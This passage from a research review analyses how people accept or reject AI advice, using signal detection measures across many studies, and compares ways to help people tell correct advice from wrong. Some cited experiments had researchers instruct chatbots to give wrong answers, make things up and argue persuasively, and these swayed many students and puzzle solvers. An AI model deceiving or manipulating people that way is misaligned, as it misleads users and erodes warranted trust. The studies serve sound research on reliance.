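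People may also give too much weight to agreement between sources that share errors. In another of Sorkin's experiments, participants received estimates from two groups of simulated advisers. The advisers in one group were individually better but tended to make the same errors, so the group as a whole was no more informative than the other. Participants gave the group with shared errors slightly more weight, and they showed the same bias when that group was less informative.

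## Can people tell correct AI advice from wrong advice?

In most studies that report correct and wrong AI advice separately, people accept correct advice more often, so they have some ability to tell the two apart, though it is usually weak. The criterion varies much more across studies. In some, people reject most of the advice that contradicts them, and in others they accept four out of five wrong answers.

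### Ten datasets in which people switched too rarely

Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets from earlier experiments, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions in two of them, and doctors classified growths filmed during colonoscopies in another two. In the others, people looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or predicted which offenders the police would arrest again. The AI advisers ranged from a simple text classifier to ChatGPT 3.5 and were right 77% of the time overall.

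Out of 100 typical cases, the AI was right on 77. People working alone gave the same answer as the AI on 56 of those and a different answer on 21. They also disagreed with it on 13 of the 23 cases it got wrong. When the AI contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore gained about seven correct answers by switching and lost about three.

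Berger and colleagues express final accuracy on a two-choice task as a sum of three terms. With u for the person's accuracy alone and p for the AI's accuracy,

accuracy = u × p + u × (1 − p) × (1 − F) + (1 − u) × p × H

In this formula, H and F cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree. The first term is the share of cases that both get right. The second is the share where the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice. The third is the share where the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person accepts its advice. If both start out wrong, the final answer is wrong too, so those cases add nothing. The formula assumes that people never abandon an answer the AI shares, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's.

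The counts above imply that people were right on 69% of cases by themselves. Putting that figure into the formula gives 53% + 13% + 8%, or about 74%. Advice helped, but people would have done better by copying the AI every time.

Acceptance rates of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of +0.63. These people could barely tell correct advice from wrong, and they leaned strongly towards rejecting advice. Both values are calculated from averages across very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

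The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, or about 62%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, β* is 13/21, or 0.62, and the best criterion is −1.12.

| When the AI disagrees | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right on disagreements | Right on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0% | 0% | 38% | 69% |
| What people did | 34% | 20% | 52% | 74% |
| Always switch | 100% | 100% | 62% | 77% |
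| Same d′, best criterion | 91% | 82% | 63% | 77% |

Moving the criterion to its best position would raise accuracy on the disagreements from 52% to 63%. But people would then accept nearly all of the AI's advice, and would do only one percentage point better than if they always switched to the AI's answer. A d′ of 0.43 is too low for their judgment to add much to the AI's. To get three-quarters of the disagreements right, they would need a d′ of about 1.25, almost three times as high.

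People may not have been quite as conservative as +0.63 suggests. In four of the datasets (both sets of sentiment reviews, the hotel reviews and the headlines), the people who received advice never answered without it, so Berger and colleagues inferred their acceptance from a control group without AI. They recorded an acceptance rate of zero for any case on which everyone in the control group already agreed with the AI. Counting these cases as refusals, when there was nothing to accept, lowers both rates and raises c. They also counted ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts on headlines as wrong advice, although such a verdict gives the reader no answer to adopt. These choices can't explain the whole pattern, because people also switched too rarely in the other six datasets, which recorded each person's answer without advice.

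### Hotel reviews and book reviews

Two different problems lie behind the averages. In the hotel-review task, people were right 51% of the time, barely above chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the AI was also right in about 87% of the disagreements. At those odds, someone with little ability to judge the advice should accept nearly all of it. Participants had low sensitivity, but they could have done much better without improving it, by rejecting less of the advice.

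For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. By the same reasoning, the AI was right in about 42% of disagreements, so always switching to the AI's answer would be less accurate than ignoring it. The participants' criterion was already close to neutral, roughly where it should have been. To gain much from the advice, they had to recognise when the AI was right to contradict them, and they were not good enough at that.

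A training course or warning that moved everyone's criterion in the same direction would therefore help with one of these tasks and either have no effect on the other or somewhat harm performance in it. Berger and colleagues also grouped people by their unaided skill and found no systematic difference in how the groups used advice, although the weaker performers had more reason to accept it.

### Asking a second person instead

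Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with a procedure in which nobody has to judge advice. In this "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and the AI assess the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this procedure by pairing people's recorded answers from the conditions without AI. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Their signal detection model correctly predicted which approach would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons, including some where the advice came with explanations and some split by skill.

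The procedure needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and in about a third on average. Each additional correct decision takes roughly eight extra human judgments. That effort would be easier to justify for a possible melanoma than for a beer review.

The tree's performance depends heavily on who breaks the tie. It beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the most skilled third, with the largest gain when the first person was unskilled. It did slightly worse than AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the least skilled third. Berger and colleagues suggest using scarce experts, such as senior doctors, as tie-breakers, who would then see only the disputed cases.

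They attribute the tree's advantage both to people's poor ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and to their reluctance to accept it. The averages suggest that the reluctance mattered most. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. If siding with the AI is scored as accepting its advice, the tie-breakers' d′ is 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of people who saw the advice, but their c is −0.31, compared with +0.63 for the advised people. If the advised people had kept their own d′ and adopted the tie-breakers' criterion, about nine-tenths of the difference would have disappeared.

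At those rates, tie-breakers settled about 62% of the disagreements correctly, the same share as always following the AI would have. So, averaged over the ten datasets, the tree was about as accurate as the AI alone. The tree still has advantages where the law or a professional body requires a human decision, and it can outperform both the person and the AI when each is accurate and they make different mistakes. If all errors were unrelated, people judging advice on book reviews would have needed a d′ of about 2.3 to match the tree.

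The tree's main weakness was clearest on the hotel reviews, where the tie-breakers were guessing. Its expected accuracy there was only about 70%, far below the AI's 87%, although this was also where it had its largest advantage over showing people plain AI advice. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of the advice that added explanations or other information. The tree was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses were on hotel reviews, and the largest, of six points, came when participants also learned how accurate the AI was.

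### Studies in which people accepted too much

Recent experiments with language models found almost the opposite. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 238 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and 121 worked without one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time.

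Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62 and a very liberal c of −1.14. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They were also 12 points more confident than the unaided group on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

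In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The last conversation was always about a question the student had felt very unsure of, and the model always argued against the student's first answer.

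In the experiment without feedback, about 89% of students adopted the model's answer in that last conversation. It made no difference whether the model had been right or wrong in all four earlier conversations, and students were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. A parallel experiment told students the correct answer after each conversation. In that experiment, 95% of students adopted the last answer when the model had been right all four times, compared with 61% when it had been wrong all four times.

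Health professionals accept many wrong recommendations too. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted or rejected diagnoses and recommendations that a language model had written for fictional patients. Each person saw 10 correct and 11 deliberately wrong ones, and learned after each decision whether it was right. They accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.98 and a c of −0.49. The true acceptance rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections.

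These participants also rated their trust in each recommendation. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an even stronger effect in mammography. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

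Another medical study found high acceptance of AI advice, but with a much more accurate AI. In Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images alone, and again three months later with an AI that was right on 95 of them. Their unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings, and in 79% of those they gave the AI's answer the second time.

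The published counts of right and wrong diagnoses imply that the clinicians accepted about 85% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice in these disagreements. These rates give a d′ of about 1.6, the highest in the table below. The 30% figure is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only five images.

| Study | Advice counted | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
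| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | Disagreements | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| Peters and Scharlau, image sorting | Disagreements | 74% | 35% | 1.05 | −0.13 |
| Yi and colleagues, ear images | Disagreements | about 85% | about 30% | about 1.6 | about −0.3 |
| Jones and colleagues, first conversation, student sure | Disagreements | 84% | 57% | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Jones and colleagues, last conversation, student unsure, feedback | Disagreements | 76% | 82% | −0.21 | −0.81 |
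| Choudhury and colleagues, patient vignettes | All advice | 84% | 50% | 0.98 | −0.49 |
| Shaw and Nave, reasoning puzzles | All advice consulted | 93% | 80% | 0.62 | −1.14 |

These values are calculated as if each group were one person, so small differences between rows mean little. The slightly negative d′ for unsure students is compatible with having no ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice. The differences in the criterion are too large to dismiss for this reason.

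### Why the studies disagree

Part of the gap comes from counting coincidental agreement as acceptance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often physicians reach the AI's wrong diagnosis on their own. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and physicians could see it, they gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they gave the same diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). If seeing the suggestion never dissuaded physicians who would have agreed with it anyway, it changed the minds of only about 28% of those who would otherwise have disagreed, not far from the 20% that Berger and colleagues found. The difference between 57% and 40% was not statistically significant, so the 28% is uncertain.

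The same correction matters for the puzzles, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, which people might have given anyway. Suppose that the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as the group without it, and that every error in that group was the intuitive answer. Then at least 56% of those who would not have given the chatbot's wrong answer on their own still adopted it. The corrected rates put c at −0.63 or lower, which is at least as far toward accepting advice as the average across the ten datasets was toward rejecting it. The correction therefore narrows the gap between the puzzles and those datasets but does not close it.

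#### Answering before seeing the advice

People may want to defend an answer they have just given. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists made 24 classifications unaided and then again with AI support. Their average accuracy rose only one or two percentage points from 63%. The nurses, radiologists and puzzle solvers, who accepted much more advice, did not have to give their own answer first.

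Other results don't fit this explanation. All the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had answered first, yet most switched. The ear clinicians had also answered first, although after three months they may have forgotten their answers. In the ten datasets, not everyone had just committed to an answer. Four datasets compared separate groups of people, and the colonoscopy doctors had at least two weeks between their unaided and aided sessions. Answering first may make people more reluctant to switch, but comparing these studies can't show by how much, because the tasks and advisers also differed.

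#### A label or a conversation

Jones and colleagues have better evidence on the form of the advice, because they assigned it at random. In their third experiment, some students talked with the model and others saw only a one-line hint stating its answer. The last question was the one each student had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always gave the wrong answer. Of the students who talked with the model, 42% abandoned their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the hint.

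The second figure is close to the 20% in the ten datasets, where most of the advice was a bare label or a probability. A language model that gives arguments for its answer can apparently sway people much more. However, this model was instructed to be as persuasive as possible, whether or not its answer was true. An ordinary assistant that gives a wrong answer by mistake might give weaker arguments or show uncertainty.

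#### Difficulty and confidence

People who know little about a question have little evidence to judge advice by. Across the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, students began with questions they felt very sure about. When the model disagreed with them in these first conversations, they accepted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones. They ended with the questions they were least confident about, where the truth of the answer made no detectable difference to whether they accepted it. The order of the questions could have contributed, but within each experiment students were also easier to persuade when their initial confidence was lower.

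This suggests that difficulty both lowers d′ and makes people more willing to accept advice. The hotel reviews are an exception, because people were close to guessing but still rejected far too much advice. They may not have realised how poor their own judgments were. Almost anyone may believe they can spot a fake review, even a student who might feel ignorant when faced with a physics question. How difficult a task feels may therefore predict acceptance better than how difficult it is, though neither study separated the two.

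#### Expertise

Experts are generally better at resisting wrong advice. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow it. The mammography results indicate that sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, increases with experience. If every wrong rating counts as acceptance of a wrong suggestion, d′ is about 0 for the least experienced readers and 0.8 for the most experienced. The true values may be higher, because some readers will have chosen a wrong category that the AI had not suggested.

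Experts may also reject more good advice. The three professors in the ear study accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors had been much more accurate than the senior residents when working alone, but because the AI was nearly always right, they ended up less accurate with its advice (90% against 94%). Three people are too few to represent professors in general.

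In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. The ear clinicians also abandoned correct diagnoses that the AI supported, in 33 readings. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary variation between two readings of the same image. Some apparent acceptance and rejection of advice is therefore just people changing their minds.

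#### How good people expect the AI to be

A high acceptance rate is a mistake only if the advice is not accurate enough to justify it. The ear clinicians adopted the AI's answer in 79% of disagreements and still accepted too little, since their final accuracy was 90% and the AI's was 95%. The nurses and physicians accepted a smaller share of wrong recommendations than the puzzle solvers did, but their AI was right less than half the time. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice were equally serious errors, their best criterion was about +0.10, so their actual criterion of −0.49 was too liberal.

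Experimenters need plenty of wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so they often build an adviser much worse than the ones people use every day. The puzzle solvers accepted far too many answers from a chatbot that was wrong on half the puzzles, but the same behaviour would have been reasonable, or even too cautious, with a good chatbot. Someone with a d′ of 0.62 who expected a chatbot to be right 80% of the time should have set c at about −2.2 and accepted almost all its answers, and the puzzle solvers were stricter than that.

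Jones and colleagues found that students' acceptance of AI advice started high and fell only when they had evidence of errors. In the third experiment, students who received feedback gave up a correct answer for a previously reliable model's wrong one 67% of the time, and for a previously unreliable model's 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students could adjust their criterion to the model's record, but only with feedback. The adjustment also made those with the reliable model more likely to accept its first mistake.

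People also use AI advice differently when they are paid for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI answered more questions than an unaided group but got fewer right when nothing depended on accuracy. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought the AI's advice less and overrode it more often. Shaw and Nave combined payments with feedback in a later study, and wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy.

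### What a more reliable AI changes

Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Pass*, tested the effect of AI reliability in a task with money at stake. Participants decided whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games. One group received recommendations from a highly reliable AI, another received them from a less reliable AI, and a third received none.

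With the more reliable AI, accuracy and d′ rose, but c did not change. Participants followed more of its recommendations to pass on a bet, but not more of those to place one. The payoffs encouraged betting, so advice to bet often matched what participants already wanted to do. Advice to pass was more useful because it could stop a bad bet. Participants still gave the recommendations too little weight, as people did in the ten datasets.

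The higher d′ measures how well people judged whether to bet. It can rise even if they get no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Suppose a person who favours neither answer is right about 60% of games alone and copies the AI on a random half of them. An AI that is right 70% of the time would bring their accuracy to 65% and their task d′ to 0.77. An AI that is right 90% of the time would bring them to 75% and 1.35, although they would still be choosing at random when to follow it. Likewise, a stable c means that people were no readier to bet, but they may still have become readier to accept advice. To find out whether reliability improves people's judgment of advice, researchers would have to compare how often each group accepted correct and wrong advice that contradicted their own view.

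## What helps people tell right advice from wrong, and what only makes them accept more or less?

Designers have tried warnings, explanations, confidence scores, delayed advice and feedback to improve how people use AI advice. Each can change how readily people accept advice (the criterion), how well they tell correct advice from wrong (sensitivity), or both.

Suppose a person accepts 70% of an AI's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of −0.14. The table shows the effect of changing either value while holding the other constant. The last column assumes a two-choice task and an AI that is right 80% of the time.

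| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 40% | 68% |
| Criterion raised by 0.3 | 59% | 29% | 61% |
| Criterion lowered by 0.3 | 80% | 52% | 73% |
| Sensitivity raised by 0.5 | 78% | 31% | 76% |

A change in the criterion c always moves the two acceptance rates in the same direction, because c has the same sign in both basic equations, H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c). One kind of error therefore falls while the other rises. Sensitivity, d′, has opposite signs in the two equations, so a rise in d′ can reduce both kinds of error.

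Changing people's criterion for accepting advice can still help, as in the third row of the table and in the hotel reviews that Berger and colleagues analysed. But choosing the right direction requires knowing whether the AI is more accurate than the people using it, and that direction can change when the AI changes.

### Warnings to be sceptical

Many chatbots display a notice that their answers may be wrong. Peters and Scharlau tested a fuller version of this notice in their image-sorting study. They ran four experiments, testing each of two tasks once in a laboratory and once online. The supposed AI was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

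Before the advice began, all 131 participants read that the AI had done very well in a test but could still make errors. One group read simply that they should use its classifications. The other group also read that some errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

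| | Told to be sceptical | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, all trials | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted, all trials | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| d′ and c, all trials | 1.19; −0.45 | 1.17; −0.49 |
| Switched to correct advice after disagreeing | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice after disagreeing | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| d′ and c, disagreements | 1.06; −0.12 | 1.04; −0.13 |

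The d′ and c values come from each group's pooled counts. The paper's summary of switching has its "yes" and "no" columns reversed, so it appears to show people adopting 65% of the wrong advice and 26% of the correct advice. The table uses figures from the paper's more detailed breakdown, which has the columns in the right order.

The instruction hardly changed anything. In Peters and Scharlau's own analysis, which used task judgments, advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice (1.4 against 1.5) and lost slightly less from wrong advice (0.64 against 0.68). Only the difference in gains was distinguishable from zero in their model. A tiny increase in the criterion for accepting advice would produce this pattern. Only one of the four experiments, the one with abstract forms in the laboratory, showed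 the benefit they had expected.

A warning that had more effect might have made participants' decisions worse. Over the whole study, the AI was right in 66% of its disagreements with participants. With a d′ of 1.05 and equally serious errors, the best criterion on those trials was −0.65. Participants were already too sceptical, with a criterion of −0.13, and settled 71% of the disagreements correctly. A warning that raised c by another 0.3 would have lowered this to 68%. More scepticism would have helped in the worst block, when the AI was right less than half the time, but people warned at the start would not have known when that block would come.

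The instruction was also mild, and people read it only once. Peters and Scharlau cite one study in which a disclaimer before a chatbot conversation did not change attitudes to the chatbot's answers, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. The second result is encouraging only if people kept accepting correct answers, since a persistent warning could easily make them accept fewer answers, both correct and incorrect.

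Trust ratings also seem to follow the criterion. Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice (r = 0.37), gained more from correct advice (r = 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (r = −0.39). If trust reflected an ability to recognise good advice, the more trusting participants should not have lost more when the advice was wrong. The study measured trust and distrust with one question each, so these correlations are only a rough guide.

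Such warnings are given partly in the hope that people will look harder when something seems wrong. In a follow-up study, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) found that AI misclassifications affected how people processed images by reducing their attentional capacity. They found no sign that this helped people judge the classifications.

### Explanations

Explanations could raise sensitivity if they gave people something to check and looked different for wrong answers than for right ones. If a system explains its errors as fluently as its correct answers, its explanations give people a reason to accept both.

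In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested written explanations and separate verdicts, alone and together. The separate verdicts came from runs of the model given only the photos or only the specifications. The two middle rows of the table show the effect of each addition alone.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
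| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Every addition made people more willing to accept the AI's verdict. In the statistical model, showing separate verdicts raised acceptance by about five points for correct advice and six for wrong advice, and both increases were significant. Seeing the photo and specification verdicts agree made people more likely to go along with the AI. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions, although Mishra and colleagues had hoped it would make people more careful.

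However, this experiment could not have shown a benefit from paying attention to whether the AI's two verdicts agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. This isolated the persuasive effect of agreement but removed any information that agreement carried. In many real systems, the final answer is less reliable when the components conflict, and people who took this into account could improve their d′. The used-car result is a reason to check whether agreement predicts accuracy in a particular system before showing users whether the components agree.

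It is less certain whether written explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They raised acceptance of correct advice from about 70% to 75%, and of wrong advice only from 60% to 62%. This would mean a gain in sensitivity (d′) of a little less than 0.1, but the difference between the two increases was far from significant. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and judging by the standard error, the data are compatible with anything from no gain in d′ to a gain of almost 0.3. The data do show that the explanations lowered the criterion, which helped because two-thirds of the verdicts that people overrode were right.

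Other experiments had similar results for the criterion. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes work by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people judged answers from a language model. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the word-puzzle study by Benk and Miller, an explanation with uncertainty cues was associated with the largest shift in the task criterion and no detectable change in d′.

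Links to sources seem to help people tell right advice from wrong better than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject more of its wrong answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that sources also supported reliance on correct suggestions. Together, these two effects would mean higher sensitivity, although neither summary gives the acceptance rates needed to calculate the increase. But sources also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

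A source probably helps because people can use it to check the advice without relying on the model. The effort of checking also matters. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a set of five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. It also describes an experiment in which partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on its wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. People can inspect every step of a complete solution, but with a partial one they have to do some of the work themselves before they can find the mistake. These studies focus on wrong advice, so they don't show how much correct advice people also rejected.

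### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

An AI can provide evidence about its reliability by stating how confident it is. This evidence is useful if the AI is usually more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call metacognitive sensitivity.

Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, differs from calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to reject. Another AI might state 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. Its figures are far too high, but a person who had learned to reject every answer below 97% would accept all the right answers and reject all the wrong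 ones. Developers can often correct poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, but this doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't improve metacognitive sensitivity.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, use signal detection theory to describe an AI's metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. On a suitable scale, the AI's confidence scores form one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, and d is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. A person who judged the advice only by the AI's confidence would have a d′ equal to d. The area under the ROC curve is AUC = Φ(d/√2), the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence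 is uninformative.

To see what a person could gain, suppose they are right with probability u when working alone and are equally sure in every case. They should use the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. With p for the AI's accuracy, the best possible result is

accuracy = u × [p × Φ(r) + (1 − p) × Φ(r + d)] + p × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(u) − logit(p)]/d − d/2

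where logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers whose confidence is too low for the person to accept, and Φ(r + d) is the same share for its wrong answers. The first term therefore covers the cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the last term covers the right answers they take from the AI.

People can do better with a less accurate AI if they can more easily tell when it is wrong. Suppose a person who is right 57% of the time alone can use one of two AIs. The first is right 66% of the time, and the person can tell its right answers from its wrong ones with a d′ of 1, or an AUC of 0.76. The person does best by accepting 81% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, and is then right about 71% of the time. The second AI is right only 55% of the time, but the person can tell its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.99. The person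 does best by accepting 95% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones, and is then right about 78% of the time.

Li and Steyvers tested this prediction with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of moving dots and judged which of four colours was most common. In each of 100 trials, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct one. Each person worked with one of five assistants. The last column gives the best accuracy possible under the formula for someone with the group's starting accuracy.

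| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People alone | People with AI | Best accuracy under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, more informative confidence raised final accuracy from 67% to 78%. A change of criterion can't explain that, because copying every AI answer would have given 66% accuracy. People with the assistant that was 55% accurate also did significantly better than people with any of the three more accurate assistants whose confidence was less informative.

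The groups came close to the best accuracy under the formula, which is unusual in this literature. One group slightly exceeded it, which is possible when people are surer of some answers than others. The strength numbers in Bartlett and McCarley's colour experiments had a calculated AUC of about 0.90 but brought no detectable benefit. Participants there saw the numbers before the image, on an unexplained scale, whereas Li and Steyvers's participants saw the AI's confidence after rating their own and could compare the two directly. That may be why they used it so well, though the tasks differed in other ways, and strength numbers can add less when an aid is already 93% accurate.

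This doesn't mean developers should often prefer a less accurate model. Li and Steyvers set the assistants' properties themselves, and an AUC of 0.99 is close to perfect. They also found a wide range of AUCs among 102 variants of older open language models, but on a reading test the more accurate models generally had higher AUCs (r = 0.84). Accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity will therefore often improve together. The AI's metacognitive sensitivity makes no difference for a person with no useful knowledge of the task, because they should copy the AI whatever its confidence.

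Confidence displays can also mislead. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if its information is inaccurate. When confidence is unrelated to correctness, displaying it makes people more willing to accept some answers than others for no good reason. Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. This adds to the danger, because it weakens people's own evidence in the cases where a confident error would do the most harm.

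The same distinction applies to uncertainty expressed in words. *Is That Clear?* reports that a language model's first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce reliance on its answers, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* adds that the effect depends on the wording. Hedging can raise people's d′ if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong, but if it hedges every answer, people may just become more cautious about all of them. Li and Steyvers cite evidence that people identify correct answers better when a model's explanations convey its confidence well, which suggests that verbal confidence can help people as numerical confidence does.

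### Advice only some of the time

An AI could also withhold its least certain answers. If most of those would have been wrong, the remaining advice becomes more accurate. To get the full benefit, people then need to lower their criterion, accepting advice more readily.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people accept an AI's advice more or less often when it sometimes abstains. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every one or stayed silent on some. The silences were random and all the advice was appropriate in both conditions, so any difference between them came from the experience of selective advice rather than from its quality.

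Selective advice increased acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance and tended to reduce it among those who did not. With constant advice, the self-described experts accepted less as the session went on, although the AI was never wrong and nobody received feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline, which was smaller with selective advice, to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with their own opinions.

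The experiment included no wrong advice, so the false alarm rate and d′ can't be calculated. Accepting more advice could only help, which limits what can be concluded from the exploratory finding that selective advice made the self-described experts more accurate. With an AI that sometimes erred, the same change might have led them to accept more errors. A designer also can't assume that selective advice will make everyone more receptive, because novices, who usually have the most to gain from good advice, tended to become less receptive.

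### Advice before or after a first look

People may judge advice better if they have already formed their own view. Melina Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with students who had learned to recognise cancers in mammograms. In each of two experiments, 20 students searched 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer, under each of two arrangements. The software prompted them with red boxes, which marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images and the wrong place in 20. The other 20 had no prompt. The software also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images.

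The first experiment compared prompts shown with the image with prompts that students could request after answering. The second compared prompts shown with the image with prompts that always appeared after a first answer, which the student could then confirm or change.

| Experiment | When prompts appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | On request, after a first answer | 32% | 17% |
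| Second | With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Second | Always, after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference |

Optional prompts mainly made students report fewer cancers, whether real or not. Students asked for the prompts on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer (40%) than when there was none (35%), so they were poor at recognising when they needed help. The group averages give a criterion (c) of −0.06 with automatic prompts and +0.24 with optional ones. Kunar's analysis, based on individual students and separated by type of prompt, shows the criterion moving in the opposite direction, which is hard to reconcile with more misses and fewer false alarms. She describes a similar mismatch in the second experiment as puzzling, so the error rates are a safer guide than the published c.

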